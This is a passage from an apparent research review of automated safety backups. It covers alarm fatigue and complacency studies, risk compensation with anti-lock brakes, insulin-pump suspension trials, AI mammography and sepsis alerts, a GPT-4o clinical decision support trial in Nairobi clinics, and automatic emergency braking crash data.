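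A plant cannot use "above 70 percent" as a pass mark for an alarm. When hazards are rare, an alarm that never sounds is right nearly all the time. Reliability alone does not determine an alert's effect, since the two faulty alerts in the student experiment were both 60 percent reliable and one did far more damage than the other. The break-even point must also depend on how well people do without the alarm.

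That may help explain a surprising result from Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*. They showed young drivers dashcam clips of one to five seconds and asked them to respond as soon as they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every clip contained a hazard, and three beeps warned of it in four out of five clips. When the beeps came half a second before the hazard began to develop, drivers located it about 0.4 seconds sooner, but their accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a driver who brakes that much sooner has 8 more metres in which to stop.

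In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half the clips contained a hazard, so the beeps could be false. A fifth of the beeps were false for one group and half for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them, and a statistical test favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no benefit.

The researchers had also changed how common hazards were, and these drivers were right about 93 percent of the time, which left a beep that was 80 percent reliable little to add. The result therefore doesn't establish that a 20 percent share of false alarms is enough to make a warning useless. Song and Wolfe acknowledge that warnings might help more if the drivers were distracted or the hazards were harder to see. A watchdog is meant for distracted drivers, so the experiment may have tested it where it was least needed.

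### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many needless alarms start to ignore them or respond late, an effect known as *alarm fatigue* or "crying wolf". This is a particular danger for watchdogs that monitor rare hazards, because most of their alarms can be false even when the detector is good.

A single false alarm can slow drivers' response to a real warning if the false one comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in a driving simulator that warned them, through the dashboard or loudspeakers, to make way for an ambulance or police car. Each driver got three alerts about 18 seconds ahead, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was real delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average. Those who got the false alert first delayed it by 8.5 seconds at their first real one. By the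 last alert, when both groups had experienced one real and one false alert, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, too close to count as different.

A bad first impression had a harmful but temporary effect. An operator introducing a watchdog might do well to run it silently at first and turn on the warnings only after removing the most common causes of false alarms. Spoken alerts led to an average delay of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for written ones, and switching from written to spoken alerts requires no machine learning.

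Averages can hide people who respond to every alarm the same way. Weibull and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tenth of participants answered either every alarm or none. These participants explained that this freed their attention for the main task. Warnings don't protect someone who ignores them all, however good the watchdog's sensors are.

Distrust may also spread from one alarm to another. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges whose alerts differed in reliability. Participants did not appear to judge the alerts separately. If plant operators behave the same way, adding a learned watchdog that alerts often could weaken their response to an excellent hardwired alarm next to it. The usual argument for layering, that a mediocre extra layer can do no harm, would then fail whenever both layers depend on the same person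 to respond.

### Complacency

*Complacency* is the opposite failure, in which people check too little because the automation seems reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

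After about 20 minutes, people working with automated routines of constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routines' misses than people whose routines varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment seems to reflect how people chose to direct their attention more than laziness, with busier people leaving more to the machine.

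This is a problem for any watchdog meant to relieve a busy operator, because that relief makes its misses dangerous. Deliberately varying a real watchdog's reliability would be perverse, but training sessions could include simulated misses. False alarms might even offer some protection, though few designers would choose to keep operators alert that way. Song and Wolfe mention a simulator study in which drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better when it later missed a critical event.

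### Do people take more risks when protected?

Complacency concerns attention, while *risk compensation* is the broader claim that people who feel protected behave less cautiously and so lose some of the safety they have gained. In its strongest form, called risk homeostasis, people have a level of risk they will accept and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. A device that doesn't change this level would then bring no lasting benefit.

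The best-known test involved anti-lock brakes, a conventional watchdog without machine learning. They detect when a wheel is about to lock and ease the brake pressure so that the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, as described in *Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures*. Random assignment mattered because cautious drivers might otherwise have chosen the safer cars. The cars with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

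Later studies found less behavioural adaptation. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely but went no faster, possibly because traffic was dense. Drivers had not been randomly assigned to taxis with or without the brakes, so some other difference between them could explain the closer following. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (2001), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues measured the speed of ordinary cars in Ohio with a laser speed gun and used their number plates to look up which had anti-lock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed on wet or dry roads and concluded that behavioural adaptation was not occurring in real driving.

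That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The Oslo taxis also showed no difference in speed, so measuring speed alone would not have revealed their shorter following distances. A roadside speed gun also cannot detect whether a driver is paying attention.

Still, the strong form of the theory looks wrong. A US government evaluation, quoted by Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009), estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced nonfatal car crashes by 6 percent but hardly changed the overall number of fatal ones. Federal Register's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) breaks the result for fatal crashes into a 13 percent fall in collisions with pedestrians and a 9 percent rise in cars running off the road. Compensation could have contributed to the rise, but so could drivers steering too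 sharply in emergencies, since anti-lock brakes let them steer while braking hard.

An index proposed by the traffic researcher James Hedlund may help explain the difference between Munich and Ohio. The index, which the Flemish research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) included in its review of the subject, predicts when people will compensate for a safety measure. It is based on whether they notice the measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. A taxi driver feels the brakes working every day and earns more by hurrying. Many of the Americans in a telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe did not know what anti-lock brakes did, or whether their own car had them. On a closed track, by contrast, people who had received an explanation and some practice drove faster and braked later than a group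 with ordinary brakes and no explanation.

Knowing more about a safety device can also go along with fewer accidents. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners and got about 21,000 usable replies. With mileage, age and other differences accounted for, drivers with anti-lock brakes reported about 3 percent fewer accidents, which could easily be chance. Among these drivers, those who understood the brakes better reported fewer accidents. Perhaps knowing how to use a device protects drivers in a way that merely feeling safer does not.

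Going by Hedlund's questions, a watchdog that warns every day gives people far more to adapt to than one that acts once in several years. Song and Wolfe cite a road study in which drivers with collision warnings reacted faster when they got too close, but also tended to follow at shorter distances.

Whether compensation cancels the benefit depends on the watchdog's coverage, the fraction c of accidents it prevents. The benefit is cancelled when the number of demands rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c). At 10 percent coverage, that is an 11 percent rise. At 60 percent, demands would have to rise to two and a half times their original number, and none of these studies found a change in behaviour of that order. But the calculation assumes that the new demands are no harder than the old ones, and drivers who follow more closely create the demands that leave a watchdog the least time to act.

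### When the person is the watchdog

An automated car with a human supervisor, such as the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018, reverses the roles of controller and watchdog. Psychologists have had reason to distrust this arrangement since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped within the first half hour. Researchers have since observed the same decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in computer security monitoring, partly automated train driving and industrial process control.

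The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge built a wider argument on such findings in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not automate. These tasks include watching for rare failures, which people do badly, and taking over when a failure occurs, which requires practice that the automation has removed. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

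Her argument strongly supports not making a person the last line of defence, but it supports giving that role to a machine less strongly. A machine does not get bored, and leaving the person in primary control keeps their skills in use. But vigilance experiments measure how often people miss signals they can recognise. A learned watchdog can monitor continuously and still fail to recognise a hazard that was absent from its training data, even when a drowsy person might recognise it. No experiment described here swapped the roles on the same task and compared the accidents.

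In the 1993 flight simulation, participants monitored well for half an hour at a time when they had nothing else to do, but badly when they were also flying. This suggests that human supervisors monitor poorly partly because they have other work, which a plant can reduce. Having a machine monitor instead does not remove the problem if the machine only warns, because a busy person still has to respond.

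### Could a learned watchdog do better?

Reducing false alarms would probably help most. If Schuler's pooled relationship held over the whole range, raising the share of alarms that are real from 10 to 50 percent would raise unchecked compliance by about 30 percentage points. The watchdog would have to do this by better distinguishing hazards from safe conditions, because simply making it less sensitive would cause it to miss more hazards. A learned watchdog that reads many signals at once might reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, but the tests on runway images gave little sign of this, since three-quarters of the combined watchdogs' rejections were needless. The experiments with people used scripted false alarms, so they show the value of having fewer but not whether a learned watchdog can achieve that.

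Several teams have tested graded warnings, which estimate how likely a hazard is instead of simply sounding an alarm, with modest results. Schuler found that people who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid showed its verdict and how certain it was. Its sensitivity corresponds to being right about 93 percent of the time, with no bias toward either kind of error. The people using it did little better than the least efficient models of teamwork predicted, and they combined information much less well than pairs of humans did. They mostly gave the aid too little weight.

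*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports a more hopeful result from experiments in which people helped an image classifier that was right 80 percent of the time. When the classifier used an improved self-assessment to decide when to ask for help, participants reported about 34 percent more trust, stepped in less often when it was right, and let fewer of its errors pass. But each round had only eight participants, who labelled pictures without danger or time pressure. The person was also backing up the machine, the reverse of the arrangement this report examines.

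Explanations have the least evidence behind them. An operator who knows why an alarm sounded could check the reason, but must be able to tell a good reason from a bad one. Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* followed the automation's advice in 75 percent of straightforward trials and in 68 percent of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished between the two. A driver with two seconds to brake also has no time to read an explanation, though a ship's crew watching hydrogen spread through a tank room may have minutes. The hydrogen design's forecasts, with their error bands, would give the crew a graded warning and a reason they could check. A test with crews would have to include both true and false forecasts and measure what people did next.

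## Clinical studies of automated backups for patients and clinicians

Researchers have tested watchdog devices on patients, in several cases by giving the device to half the participants at random. Some act by themselves, as Auto GCAS does in the F-16, and others only prompt a clinician to reconsider a decision.

### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that delivers small amounts of insulin continuously under the skin, and they add larger doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures or a coma. A glucose sensor can sound an alarm, but as *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* points out, the person may already be unconscious.

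Some pumps therefore stop the insulin without waiting for a response. *Threshold suspension* is a hardwired watchdog that stops the pump when the sensor reads at or below a fixed level, usually 70 mg/dL. *Predictive suspension* is model-based, not learned. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes one version, Basal-IQ, which uses simple linear regression to fit a straight line through recent readings and forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stops the insulin if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or the current reading is below 70 mg/dL, and restarts it once glucose begins to rise.

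If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, Basal-IQ stops the insulin at about 110 mg/dL, 40 minutes before a threshold pump set at 70 would. Stopping early matters because insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose. But the predictive pump will sometimes stop insulin for a fall that would have levelled off anyway.

Stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a while, because someone who goes without insulin for too long can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Both kinds of pump therefore limit a suspension to two hours.

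*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports on ASPIRE In-Home, a trial of threshold suspension. The 247 participants had each had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial run. For three months, 121 of them, chosen at random, used a pump that could suspend itself, and the rest used a pump and sensor without that feature.

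| Result over three months | With suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time lows per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of a night-time low (depth × duration, in mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Severe episodes (coma, seizure or need for medical help) | 0 | 4 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

The share of night-time readings below 50, the most dangerous range, was 57 percent lower with suspension. Long-term average glucose, which doctors estimate from a blood test, hardly changed in either group, so patients had fewer lows without much higher glucose overall. The severe episodes are weaker evidence, because all four would occur in the control group about one time in 15 even if the feature made no difference.

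The trial also shows that a fixed limit acts late. On 1,438 nights the pump stayed off for the full two hours, after which a third of the readings were still below 70. Two hours after the insulin restarted, only 4 percent were that low, but 26 percent were above 200, which is too high. Some of the rise may have come from food, which the researchers did not track.

The researchers counted episodes of low blood sugar with the same kind of sensor that triggers the pump to stop. If the sensor reads too high during a low, the pump keeps delivering insulin and the researchers don't count the episode. Four people had severe episodes, and one person's sensor never read below 76 during the episode, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept delivering insulin. The participants also knew which pump they had, and Medtronic, which makes both pumps, sponsored the trial and helped analyse the data.

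The PROLOG trial (Forlenza et al., 2018) tested Basal-IQ's predictive insulin suspension on 103 adults and children at home. Each person spent three weeks with the feature and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 2.6 percent with the feature and 3.2 percent without it, or roughly 37 minutes a day instead of 46. Average glucose did not differ significantly. The one episode of severe hypoglycemia occurred during a period without the feature.

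Neither trial compared the two designs, so their results don't show which is better. ASPIRE selected people who often had lows at night and measured the size of each low, while PROLOG took a broader group and measured time spent low across the whole day. The case for prediction over a fixed limit therefore still depends mostly on the reasoning about delay. The wider evidence has similar limits. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two methods, ten of them randomised. Manufacturers paid for five and gave equipment or other help to three more.

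How well a predictive pump works also depends on why glucose is falling. For *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy*, researchers lowered volunteers' glucose in three ways. After an extra dose of insulin, predictive suspension raised the average lowest reading from about 60 mg/dL to 67. When the researchers increased the overnight insulin, suspension raised the average from 49 to 70, though only six people took part. After exercise it made almost no difference, 61 against 63, and the pump suspended insulin in only nine of 13 people. Stopping the pump removes the cause of the fall when the pump is delivering too much insulin overnight, but probably not after exercise, when muscles are using up the glucose.

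A newer pump from the company that makes Basal-IQ uses a 30-minute forecast to adjust insulin continuously, according to *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology*. The forecast is now part of the main controller, so trials of this pump no longer test a watchdog.

### A second look at mammograms

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added AI software. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women.

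The software had two functions. *Normal triaging* tagged the 57 percent of examinations that looked least suspicious, and radiologists could see the tag before they started. The *safety net*, a learned watchdog, acted only when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the model rated it highly suspicious. It then showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

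| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The model rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The alert appeared, because a radiologist had judged it normal | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 percent of the alerts they saw, and 9 percent of those alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. On the evidence so far, more than nine in ten were therefore false activations, but they took up little of the radiologists' time. An alert appeared in about one examination in 117, and the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations the safety net flagged, compared with 30 seconds for those the software had not classified.

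After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The 204 cancers linked to the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so it could explain most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because each examination had a second reader who might have caught some of them.

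The recall rate was also slightly lower with the software, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, but chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, the "normal" tag could have caused it by making radiologists less inclined to recall women whose scans carry it. The safety net could not have lowered the rate, because its alerts can only add recalls.

That tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 tagged examinations in the control group, where their viewing software did not show the tag. At the same rate, they would have found about 36 among the tagged examinations in the AI group, but they found only 20. The counts are small and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so this is weak evidence at most. Such a shortfall would be expected if radiologists read tagged scans less carefully, and the median reading time for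 those scans was 16 seconds. A hospital that wanted only the safety backup could leave out the tag.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and had to weight the data to correct for it. A test with a made-up intervention found almost no remaining difference, which is reassuring, but random assignment would have prevented the problem.

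Finding more cancers also does not necessarily save more lives. About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating those cases harms patients without benefiting them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected pointed to real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to help answer both questions.

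A more telling measure is the rate of *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening by more than the margin the researchers had set. That is a weaker finding than the "cut" in the headline of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

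MASAI did not test a watchdog, however. The AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, and only those who scored 10 had two radiologists read their scans, according to AusDoc. This was partly to save work, and it reduced screen reading by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a pure watchdog in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. They kept both human readers and added AI as an extra one that could only send cases for further review. This arrangement could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists alone, close to PRAIM's figure for the safety net.

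### A language model behind the clinician

A mammogram poses one question, but a clinician in primary care may see a feverish baby and then an adult with chest pain. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried a watchdog that covers nearly all of this work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, AI Consult. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checks what is there and returns one of three levels:

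- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

The clinician makes every decision, so the tool can only warn. Penda had already built decision trees, without AI, into the medical record for some common conditions in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve quality, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent. Penda added the language model to catch what such rules do not cover.

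Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 39,849 visits, and 108 outside doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made each type of error.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
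| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be chance. Penda traced this to clinicians mostly not seeing the tool's red alerts or not acting on them. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so Penda could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

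Training may not explain all of the improvement, because engineers also sped up the alerts and rewrote the model's instructions during the same first month. Still, an evaluation that stopped after four weeks would have made a working detector look nearly useless.

Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, with no such drop in the other group. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, a better driver left the watchdog with harder hazards. Here the watchdog seems to have trained the clinicians rather than made them complacent. It is unclear whether this effect lasts, since an eleven-week study could not have detected a slow loss of skill.

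These results share a weakness with the insulin trial. The doctors judged care from the written notes, which the model also reads. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Part of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The ratings were also rough, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors still found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the last treatment check was green. Clinicians with the tool also took longer, with a median visit of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

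Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

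The safety reports contain two deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after the silent version of the tool raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

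### Fewer errors and better health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to test whether patients do better when their clinicians use AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it.

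Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the result, giving 23 percent lower odds of treatment failure with AI Consult. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. But the range of plausible effects ran from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The tool may prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

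The notes improved again. A panel of experts was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. However, several specific decisions the researchers checked did not clearly change, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever and whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment.

AI Consult could have improved care without a measurable change in patients' health. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that it prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the treatment was wrong. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. That would be worthwhile at four cents a patient, but far too small an effect for this trial to detect. Bilal Mateen, one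 of the trial's researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The other explanation is that the alerts did not change enough decisions. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought their response was justified in 28 percent. HSE's one-in-ten figure for industrial operators would be optimistic for these clinicians.

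Clinicians in this trial got no extra incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer than the earlier study's to what an ordinary clinic might expect. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. But a better model would mainly improve the advice, which was already mostly sound. Getting clinicians to act on that advice may require the kind of coaching that Penda used the year before the trial's results came out, but no trial has yet tested coaching separately from the alerts.

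### A sepsis alert at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a machine-learning watchdog that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research which found that the watchdog, at its usual setting, caught only 33 percent of cases among admitted patients, and that 12 percent of its alerts were right. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

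Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. It outperformed the old version at all four. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the first as higher risk 82 to 92 percent of the time. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each site at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

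| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's alert limit. Emory's limit of 37 would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases at Michigan, and Michigan's limit of 14 would have set off many more alerts at Emory. The problem also occurs outside sepsis. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed from the earlier ones.

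The 60 percent figure also omits patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model gives no reliable score until then. These patients made up 30 percent of all cases at Michigan. If we count them as misses, the model could cover at most 42 percent of cases there, even if doctors responded perfectly to every alert.

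In the last two columns of the table, one flagged patient in four to eight developed sepsis, but only one alert in 21 to 35 came within 12 hours of it. The figures differ because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off a long series of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap in another group of patients. The model ranked patients correctly 86 percent of the time when judged by whole hospital stays. When judged by individual predictions, which are closer to what a nurse would experience, the figure was 62 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

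Only 9 percent of the mammography safety net's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, which is lower than the share of patients flagged for sepsis who developed it. Radiologists still accepted almost half of the mammography alerts. These alerts came at most once per examination, when the radiologist was making a decision, and pointed to a spot that could be checked in a minute or two. A sepsis alert can come at any hour, gives a general level of risk, and may repeat 15 minutes later. Hospitals can silence repeats for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false.

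Even the accuracy figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Alerts prompt doctors to do both, so an alert could help create the case it is credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

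Their study measured prediction and was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. Some encouraging evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can change care. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues found that emergency department patients received antibiotics sooner when an early-warning system alerted both clinicians and pharmacists. The second version of Epic's model was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, but its effect on deaths is still unknown.

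Such a trial would be much easier than the one Penda's clinics would need, because death is common in sepsis. Between 7 and 13 percent of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If alerts cut the death rate from 10 percent to 8 percent, a trial of about 6,400 randomly assigned patients would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more patients if hospitals randomised whole wards, but the four health systems recorded 7,401 sepsis cases during the study alone.

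## Safety records of automated backups in cars and aircraft

Carmakers put automatic emergency braking, or AEB, into tens of millions of cars without the kind of randomised trial that tested the insulin pumps, so researchers have had to use police reports to estimate how many crashes there would have been without it. Emergency systems in aircraft have acted far less often, but their individual rescues are easier to recognise.

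### From detection to braking

AEB usually works in four steps:

1. Cameras, radar or both scan the road ahead, and software picks out cars, pedestrians and other obstacles.
2. The software divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The result is the *time to collision*.
3. If that time falls below a first limit, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light.
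4. If it falls below a second, shorter limit and the driver has not braked hard enough, the car brakes by itself.

Suppose the limits are 2.5 and 1.2 seconds, and the car is heading for a stationary lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The warning comes 37.5 metres from the lorry. If the driver does nothing, the brakes come on at 18 metres, and the car stops about a metre short of it.

Many cars use a trained network for the first step, detection. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the later steps will correctly calculate when to brake for the shadow. AEB in these cars therefore combines a learned watchdog with a model-based one, while some older versions relied on radar with little or no machine learning. The crash studies pool all these designs, so their results don't show how well learned watchdogs perform on their own.

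### Half of front-to-rear crashes

The largest American studies come from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety. Carmakers supply lists of which cars have which equipment, states supply police reports, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matches the two. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes.

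| Type of crash | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all model years | 49% |
| Front-to-rear, model years 2015–2017 | 46% |
| Front-to-rear, model years 2021–2023 | 52% |
| Front-to-rear with a moderate or worse injury | 55% |
| Frontal, with a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | 9% |

The overall and injury figures come from *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a summary by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The other figures come from MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. The last row applies to cars whose AEB also detects pedestrians.

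Cars with AEB also have the warning, so these figures measure the combined effect of both. PARTS's first study, of model years 2015 to 2020, partly separated the two. Cars that could only warn the driver had 16 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, compared with 49 percent fewer for cars that could also brake. The experiments on warnings give reason to expect this gap, since a warning depends on the driver, who may have caused the emergency.

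To estimate such reductions, analysts need to know how much the cars with and without AEB were driven, which police reports do not record. Instead, they usually count crashes that a car's own AEB could not have prevented, typically those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Suppose cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times and were hit from behind 100 times, while cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 102 times and were hit from behind 200 times. The cars with AEB presumably spent about twice as long in traffic. Their ratio of the first type of crash to the second is 0.51 instead of 1, a reduction of 49 percent. Analysts then adjust for differences such as the driver's age and the weather.

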